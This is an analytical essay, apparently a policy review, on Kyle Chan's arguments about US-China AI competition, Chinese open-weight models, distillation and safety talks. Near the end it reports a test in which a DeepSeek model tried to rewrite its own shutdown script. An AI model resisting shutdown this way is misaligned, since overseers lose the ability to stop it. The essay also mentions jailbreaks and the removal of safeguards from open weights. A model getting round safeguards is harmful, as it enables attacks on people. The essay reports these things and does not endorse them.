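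Quantization saves memory by storing numbers less precisely. A 4-bit number takes a quarter of the space of a 16-bit number, but it can have only 16 different values instead of 65,536. Moonshot built quantization into training so that its model could adjust to the coarser numbers, though very low precision can still make a model worse.

American laboratories use these techniques too, and Chan told Congress that they are also moving towards 4-bit formats. But he thinks efficiency is much more central to Chinese research, largely out of necessity. That seems right, but efficiency is an odd thing to call a separate race, because a technique that doubles what each chip can do helps most where there are the most chips, and Chinese laboratories publish many of their techniques.

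### Adoption

Chan has better evidence that Chinese models are spreading. On Hugging Face, a website where developers share models, Chinese models have overtaken American ones in total downloads. Developers have also been uploading more adapted versions of Chinese models than of American ones. Alibaba's Qwen has replaced Meta's Llama as the most popular family of open models. Airbnb's chief executive, Brian Chesky, said the company's customer service agent relies heavily on Qwen, which he called "fast and cheap". Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* also describes global adoption of Chinese open-weight models as widespread.

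Downloads are a poor measure of use, though. A developer can download a model ten times and never run it, while a company that sends a million requests a day to a closed American model adds nothing to the download count. Chan acknowledges that American companies earn far more from their models. R. David Edelman, the former White House official who appeared with him on the Brookings podcast, said companies tell him privately that Chinese models make them uncomfortable. The companies still use them for simpler work because the models cost 5 percent as much as American ones.

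Chan offers fewer numbers on AI adoption inside China, which AI Plus is meant to increase. DigiChina's *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* cites a state-backed Chinese think tank's estimate that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28 percent, compared with roughly 60 percent in the United States. This isn't a direct measure of AI use, but companies often access large models through the cloud, so China may have further to go than the United States in adopting AI.

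### Robots, phones and cars

China's clearest advantage is in physical products. The robot maker Unitree said it built over 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and the carmakers Xiaomi and Nio are testing humanoids on their assembly lines. WeRide, Pony.ai and Baidu are expanding their robotaxi services in cities around the world. ByteDance and ZTE have launched a phone whose assistant can operate apps as a person would, to order food or book a ticket, for example. However, Chinese phones of this kind have had trouble getting access to WeChat and other major apps.

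Robots draw on the same suppliers as phones and electric cars, which makes them cheaper to build in China. They also need training data, and the internet has far fewer records of machines handling objects than it has text for language models. A factory robot can record what its cameras saw, how it moved, and whether the part ended up in the right place. Engineers use those records to train a better robot, which can do more jobs, so more factories buy it and generate more data. Chan calls this a data flywheel and expects it to turn faster in China, which has by far the largest manufacturing industry.

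For that to happen, robots have to be useful enough for factories to keep them. Chan told Congress that the carmakers were still "experimenting". He also said local governments have helped set up laboratories where human operators generate training data for robots, which suggests that working robots don't yet supply enough of it. American companies may have the better software. Chan says Waymo and Tesla are widely seen as the leaders in self-driving, and Google DeepMind and the start-up Physical Intelligence make some of the best models for controlling robots. But he doubts American companies can match China's scale in production.

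### What Chan wants Washington to do

Chan's main recommendations to Congress in April concerned gaps at home, starting with energy. He wants faster permits, more resources to process requests to join the grid, and action on shortages of transformers and transmission equipment. The International Energy Agency expects American data centres to use 426 terawatt-hours a year by 2030, more than twice as much as in 2024 and about 9 percent of the country's electricity demand. That is an average of about 49 gigawatts. China added 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025. About 80 percent of it was solar and wind, which usually produce well below their maximum, but even if the new plants averaged one fifth of their capacity, they would generate about twice what those data centres need.

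He also wants the government to offer American laboratories financial or other incentives to release strong open models. He proposes a national programme to give university researchers large-scale compute, because companies now share less of their best research and universities can't afford to do the same work.

In his March essay, Chan worries more broadly that the United States is pulling its economy into "a giant, risky bet on AGI". Projections put American spending on AI computing infrastructure above $2.8 trillion by 2029. Chan notes concerns that the boom makes up a large share of economic growth, raises energy prices and hides problems elsewhere. He says there is no easy policy solution. Of his own proposals, faster power construction would probably make the bet larger, because it would make data centres easier to build. Open models and university research, which he also supports,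 are closer to a hedge, since both would be worth having if AGI took much longer than investors expect.

### Would China race if it could?

China might behave more like the United States if it had more chips and money. Chan says both necessity and policy drive its approach. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper from the USCC, which heard his testimony in 2025, calls the choice between these explanations "an open question".

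In early 2025 ChinaTalk staged a debate between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to AGI, and a Skeptic. The Believer argues that Chinese companies would build clusters as large as American ones if they could get the chips. The Skeptic replies that China added over a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but scattered them across small data centres because nobody believed in AGI enough to bet on it. Even the industry ministry's "AGI" projects aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips. ChinaTalk judged the Skeptic's case stronger, especially on government policy.

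Part of that case is now out of date. The Skeptic pointed out that no major Chinese AI start-up, except perhaps DeepSeek, was worth more than $3.3 billion. In May 2026 Chan said that some of the more successful ones were worth $40 to $50 billion. By July, according to ChinaTalk founder Jordan Schneider, DeepSeek was raising billions while telling investors to think of it as a science laboratory and not to ask about business models. Chinese investors have evidently become much more willing to bet on ambitious AI.

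Chan told Douthat that if China had the best American chips, he would expect Beijing to stick to its "current playbook" and do more of it. He again cited Beijing's reluctance to import the H200. But a government might also turn down foreign chips because it expects a long race and wants a secure supply of its own. That reluctance is good evidence only that Beijing did not think AGI was a year or two away.

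The timing of China's policies is better evidence for Chan's view. Internet Plus (2015) and the national AI plan (2017) both aimed to spread technology through the economy well before the chip controls of 2022, so Beijing seems mostly to have chosen its approach. Chinese laboratories seem to be responding more to a shortage of chips, since their leaders talk about AGI and they badly wanted the Nvidia chips that Beijing held back.

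### The case that compute decides

Schneider agrees with Chan that Chinese leaders see AI as a fairly normal technology. But in CFR's *The Real AI Race Isn’t About Models. It’s About Compute*, a July 2026 podcast, he argues that compute will matter most whatever they think. Laboratories can copy one another's data and methods, so those advantages even out over time, and how much AI a country can run matters more in the long run. He puts the compute available to the rest of the world at roughly 10 to 13 times China's, and expects the ratio to hold for five years because analysts can count the chip factories and machines on each side. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* also proposes compute as the main measure of the competition.

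This is a serious problem for Chan because it applies to adoption, the contest he thinks China is well placed to win. If every Chinese hospital and factory is to use AI agents all day, China needs an enormous number of chips to run them. The popularity of Chinese models abroad doesn't help much, because an American company that downloads Qwen provides its own chips and keeps most of the benefit. Schneider also doubts that such users give China much leverage, since they can switch models far more easily than they could replace Huawei's telecom equipment. Chan's best reply is that efficient models running on adequate Chinese chips can do many useful jobs that don't need the largest models. That would reduce China's disadvantage, but a tenfold gap is hard to close.

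The gap would matter even more if AI sped up its own development. Suppose American laboratories are six months ahead and build a model that doubles the speed of their research. While Chinese laboratories spend six months reaching the same point, the Americans make a year's worth of progress at the old rate. The Chinese laboratories then speed up as well, so they stay six months behind on the calendar, but the difference in ability has doubled. They would fall further behind if they had far fewer chips than the Americans for running AI researchers.

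Douthat put a version of this to Chan, saying that if superintelligence is two to six years away, a lead of a few months over an authoritarian rival could be extremely important. Chan answered that nobody can know the timeline and that people have overblown the AGI risk. He worries more about cyberattacks and biological weapons, so he would keep the current export controls. His answer explains why he doubts the hawks' forecast, but it doesn't show that adoption would still matter much if they were right. Factories and power plants would keep some of their value, because somebody would have to build whatever a superintelligent machine designs. But on a short timeline, the case for putting compute first is much stronger than Chan allows.

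### Signs of a change in Beijing

Schneider also warned that Beijing could change its mind quickly. The Trump administration showed little interest in AI safety until April 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos, a model with powerful hacking abilities, led it to reverse course. Schneider said the Politburo had held a study session about AGI in 2026, and Chinese leaders might be starting to pay more attention.

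Their public language has changed little. In *Keynote speech by Chinese President Xi Jinping at opening ceremony* (2026), given at the World AI Conference on 17 July, Xi placed AI in a line of technologies after the steam engine, electricity and the internet, much as Chan would have predicted. But Xi also asked how people should "get along with thinking machines", a question that does not arise with electricity. Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026) reports that he encouraged open-source development and said that AI must always stay under human control.

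By November the two governments were moving ahead with a formal AI dialogue and an emergency channel for incidents, the subject of Brookings' *What is next for the US-China AI safety dialogue?* (2026). After Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen that month, China's account of the meeting repeated the line about human control, as Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026). Such statements are compatible with Chan's view, but they can't settle whether the two countries are running the same race because, as ChinaTalk's Believer pointed out, people who worry about catastrophe from AGI presumably think that AGI is possible.

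Chan's February post named three things to watch: whether Beijing rushed to import chips, took central control of compute, or turned against open models. The evidence on chips still mostly supports his view. In the summer, Beijing let in some H200s for training but left hundreds of thousands in Hong Kong. On compute, the new Five-Year Plan gives central planners more say over where data centres go, but DigiChina describes this as an attempt to stop local governments wasting money.

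Chinese companies' openness with their models is harder to interpret. In the spring, Alibaba and Z.ai kept some new models closed because they needed revenue, according to ChinaTalk's *China’s AI Companies Are Going Closed Source*. In July, Reuters reported that the Commerce Ministry had met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss limits on foreign access to their most advanced models, as the Washington think tank CNAS (2026) recounts. Laboratory leaders at the July conference reported no government pressure to close their models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*. In August, Webster (2026) noted in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that open releases had continued despite repeated predictions that they would stop. In October, Fedasiuk (2026) predicted in *The Looming Closure of China’s AI Frontier* that they would stop for China's most powerful models.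 Even if they do, Beijing won't necessarily have joined a race to AGI, because companies have commercial reasons to close their models and officials may simply fear what hackers could do with them.

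## Chinese open models, AI safety and slowing down

On 16 July 2026 the Chinese laboratory Moonshot released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. Within a day it overtook Fable 5, Anthropic's most advanced model, on a well-known leaderboard for frontend coding (building the parts of a website or app that people see). According to The Wire China (2026), no Chinese model had topped that leaderboard before.

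Two weeks later, in *Why Washington fears China's open-source AI*, Chan (2026) said that K3 looked almost as good as the best American models and that the gap between the two countries was "much smaller than people had thought". He said Chinese models now offer "something like 90% of the capabilities" of American ones at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI and Anthropic are counting on fees to recover their spending on data centres and training, so cheap substitutes threaten their business. Chan compared this to the car and consumer electronics markets, where Chinese firms have already taken customers from American companies.

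The 90 percent figure is an impression rather than a measurement, and how much the missing 10 percent matters depends on the job. Suppose an American model does a hundred customer service tasks for $100, and a Chinese model costs a twentieth as much but fails at ten of them. If a company could tell which ten failed, it could pay $5 for the Chinese model and $10 for the American one to redo the failures, saving $85. Small differences in reliability matter more on long tasks because errors accumulate. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time will finish a 50-step job without a mistake about 61 percent of the time. At 98 percent per step, that falls to about 36 percent. Chinese models therefore probably threaten the American laboratories' business in simple tasks more than their business in the most demanding ones.

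Chan also says that people can run Chinese models on their own computers or on a cloud platform. K3 will nearly always run in the cloud, because it needs 1.4 terabytes of memory even at 4 bits per parameter. Webster notes that the most capable open models can need millions of dollars' worth of hardware to run at full capacity.

### How far behind China is

In April, Chan told Congress that the best Chinese models were "several months or more" behind. His May interview with Ross Douthat touched on the idea that China could stay three to six months behind and still catch up, according to *The U.S. and China Are Not In An A.I. Race*, a machine-made summary from Video Highlight. In July, Chan said the gap was smaller than people had thought and might be narrowing, but he gave no new figure.

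Other evidence from the year points to a fairly steady lag. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that DeepSeek's V4 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT 5.4, which had come out in February and March. DeepSeek estimated that it was three to six months behind. In September, an American laboratory reported that the newest open-weight model from Zhipu (also known as Z.ai) could build complete cyber exploits, or working attacks on software flaws, about as well as Mythos Preview. Five months earlier, Mythos Preview had been considered too dangerous for general release.

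The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on China, concluded that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. But a five-month gap is close to six months and in line with Chan's April estimate. The more worrying change is that a model five months behind the best can now do serious damage, and anyone can download this Chinese model. Chan's July guess that a Chinese model at the level of Mythos might be "around the corner" soon proved right, at least for hacking.

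Moonshot's next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, also improved a great deal at hacking. The company left material about cyberattacks out of the training data, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 percent, The Next Web reported in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). Its predecessor had scored 33 percent. On 3 December, K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models on an index by the independent tester Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026). American laboratories hold back some of their strongest models, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview, so comparisons between public models may understate the gap between open and closed models.

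### The dispute over distillation

Some of China's speed comes from distillation, in which a developer sends a stronger model a huge number of questions and trains its own model to produce similar answers. In his April testimony, Chan cited an Anthropic report on large distillation campaigns that it attributed to DeepSeek and other Chinese labs. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have described similar campaigns, which used networks of accounts to hide their origin.

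US officials and lawmakers have since raised the same accusation. In August, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent publicly asked whether Chinese developers were "using stolen materials", according to CNA's *Chinese AI models at the centre of growing divide in Silicon Valley* (2026). The House committees wrote in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models.

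Distillation is hard to stop because each request can look like ordinary use. A developer that wants a million answers a day could open 2,000 accounts and send 500 questions from each, and a busy software company might send just as many. A customer testing a model before buying it also asks many unrelated questions. A laboratory has to find the pattern across accounts, and it can't see the accounts on its competitors' systems. Chan would like the government to help American laboratories coordinate their defences.

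But he thinks distillation explains only part of China's progress. He told Congress that it can improve a model only so far, and that American researchers recognise real innovations in the papers Chinese laboratories publish. In July he said the gap was now too narrow for distillation alone to explain.

That last argument is weak. A laboratory that copied every new American model would also trail by a few months, because collecting a model's answers and training on them takes time. The Zhipu result is better evidence for Chan. Mythos Preview was not on general release, so Chinese developers would have had little chance to query it, yet Zhipu matched its hacking ability within five months. Zhipu may have learned from other American models released in between, but its result is still hard to explain if Chinese laboratories can only copy.

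### Will the models stay open?

Chan's warning about the American laboratories' business assumes that Chinese companies will keep giving good models away. He told Scientific American that companies that do this "still make money in a number of ways". Moonshot, for example, can keep selling subscriptions and access to K3 on its own servers after other companies start hosting it. *China's open AI models may start charging, Goldman says* (Dina, 2026) describes another option, charging cloud platforms to host the weights. This could bring in a lot of money because few customers can run the largest models themselves. The House committees say that some new licences already require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

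In mid-November, Alibaba launched its flagship model Qwen4-Max, which it says rivals the models of Anthropic and OpenAI, but did not release the weights (Bloomberg, *Alibaba Unveils New Flagship AI Model in Riposte to US Rivals*, November 2026). This is awkward for Chan, because in April he used Qwen's popularity as one of his main examples of what openness had achieved.

Beijing could also force companies to close their models. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reports that the Commerce Ministry's talks about limiting foreign access also covered tougher penalties for stealing AI technology, and links the talks to worries about American models like Mythos. CNAS says the options went as far as barring public release. In October, China surprised foreign users with a proposal for new export controls. Catherine Thorbecke argued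 in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing was showing it could cut off the supply but was not yet doing so.

Later events fit her reading. Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro on 4 November, less than two weeks after her column. On 3 December DeepSeek published a risk policy that keeps its commitment to open weights but adds conditions, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026). A model approved for DeepSeek's own website will need separate approval before the company releases its weights. DeepSeek will compare each candidate with the strongest model already available to download and the leading closed models.

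The comparison with downloadable models makes sense, because publishing a model adds little danger if an equally capable one is already out. But it could also let each company use earlier releases to justify its own. Now that K3.1 Pro is public, DeepSeek can cite it to defend publishing a model that is equally good at hacking.

Fedasiuk's prediction that Chinese models would close has come true for Alibaba's flagship but not for Moonshot's. *Some Chinese AI will go closed-source, but not all*, published in The Strategist in July, took a middle position that has held up best so far. It cites Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, who thinks openness has too many political advantages for the Communist Party to give up. Z.ai gained one of those advantages by releasing a large open model a day after Anthropic cut off international access to Fable 5.

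### Misuse of American and Chinese models

Open release complicates what Chan wants to do about safety. In April he asked Congress not to overlook threats from criminals, terrorists and third countries. A sophisticated attacker could split a job between American and Chinese models so that no single company sees enough of it to become suspicious. Chinese models also have weaker safeguards. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and other testers found them more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety rules.

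An attack in South Korea fits the warning about third countries. In late September and early October, someone breached several of the country's largest banks and other financial institutions. The House committees cite public reports that the attacker used a Chinese-made, open-source AI tool, designed for testing computer defences and running on a DeepSeek model.

Chan set out his remedies in an interview with his Brookings colleague Ryan Hass shortly before Trump's May summit with Xi. In *Can the US and China cooperate on AI?*, he and Hass discuss nonbinding guidelines on how models should handle requests for help with cyber, chemical and biological attacks. Common guidelines would limit what Chan calls "safety arbitrage", in which an attacker looks for the least restrictive model in either country. He also wants the two governments to set up an emergency hotline and exchange limited information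 about attempted misuse, such as example prompts and patterns of behaviour.

The information exchange would miss a lot of suspicious requests, because a company can watch for them only on its own servers. Once someone has downloaded K3.1 Pro, Moonshot can't see what they ask it. The downloaded model also lacks any protections the company runs on those servers. In a test by the safety organisation Concordia AI, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its own shutdown script 40 percent of the time without the provider's guardrails and 12 percent of the time with them, ChinaTechNews reports. Users may also be able to remove the safeguards inside the weights. The House committees say anyone can do this to Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing.

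Chan's guidelines deal with how companies deploy models and what the models refuse to do. For open models, the decision to publish the weights matters more, because nobody can take them back. DeepSeek's new policy addresses that decision more directly than anything Chan proposed in May.

### Talks without trust

The first official US-China talks on AI, held in Geneva in 2024, achieved little. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), the United States sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted export controls lifted. Chan expected Xi to make a similar request in 2026, asking the United States to limit its efforts to hold back Chinese AI. Carnegie argues that Washington should again refuse to trade chips for promises about safety.

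In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for AI incidents, as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (September 2026). The channel closely resembles Chan's hotline, but Treasury officials had said before his May interview that the two leaders would discuss cooperation against nonstate actors, so the resemblance isn't evidence of his influence.

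Many people doubt that such cooperation can work when neither government trusts the other's promises, and Chan told Congress that low trust would make it a "difficult uphill battle". In May, he argued that the two countries don't need broad trust, only a shared interest in stopping attacks on both of them. Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026) gives the same explanation for why its unofficial talks with Tsinghua University survived periods of high tension.

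This is a good answer for the hotline, since there is nothing to verify. It also works fairly well for the guidelines, because American testers can download a Chinese open-weight model and see what it refuses. Misuse reports are harder, because each government would choose what to share, and a detailed report could reveal how that government detects attackers.

The objection is strongest against agreements to limit development, because neither government can easily check what the other is training in its data centres. Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants the dialogue to aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and modestly constrain American capabilities. A July Brookings essay replies that this would treat the talks as an arms control negotiation. Chan avoids the problem by proposing much less ambitious measures.

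Even modest cooperation needs officials who can carry it out. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* argues that unless agencies can evaluate models and agree on thresholds, support from the two leaders produces "a channel rather than a process". The United States also replaces many of its senior officials whenever the administration changes.

### Racing and slowing down

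None of Chan's safety proposals would slow AI development. One of the main arguments in the United States against slowing down is that the country is in a race with China. On the June Brookings podcast, Hass noted that the Trump administration uses the idea of a race to justify limiting regulation of AI companies, and Chan said the idea "flattens everything". Five weeks later, Chan opened his explainer on K3 by calling AI "a contest between nations over global power and influence".

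Chan also writes in the explainer that it matters who uses the models and how, so his analysis had changed less than his language. But the explainer's opening supports the simple picture he had rejected in June, and the general audience it reached may not know his longer work.

In September Chan joined Elham Tabassi and Thomas Wright on Brookings' *Can we slow down AI without losing to China?* (2026), a podcast about runaway AI, regulation and competition with China. If Beijing is not racing to AGI, as he had argued earlier, slowing down looks less dangerous. But in June he also said the United States should keep a lead in cyber capabilities, and that it would be bad if China had a Mythos-level model first and could test it on American defences. Chinese models are about five months behind in hacking, so a six-month American pause might erase the whole lead.

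The effect of an American pause on Chinese progress depends partly on how much Chinese laboratories rely on distillation. If they advance mainly by copying American models, they would soon slow down too, because they would have nothing new to copy. Chan believes they advance mainly through their own research, which could continue during a pause. A pause would therefore be safer if the House committees' account of Chinese progress is right than if Chan's is, even though the committees are much more alarmed about China.

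China might also choose to slow down. In CFR's *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin rejects the common belief that it wouldn't. Chan's evidence about Beijing's priorities gives Graylin's view some support, since a government that wants AI in factories and hospitals could do much of that with existing models. The founders of DeepSeek and Moonshot would be harder to persuade, because they want to build AGI and would have a chance to take the lead.
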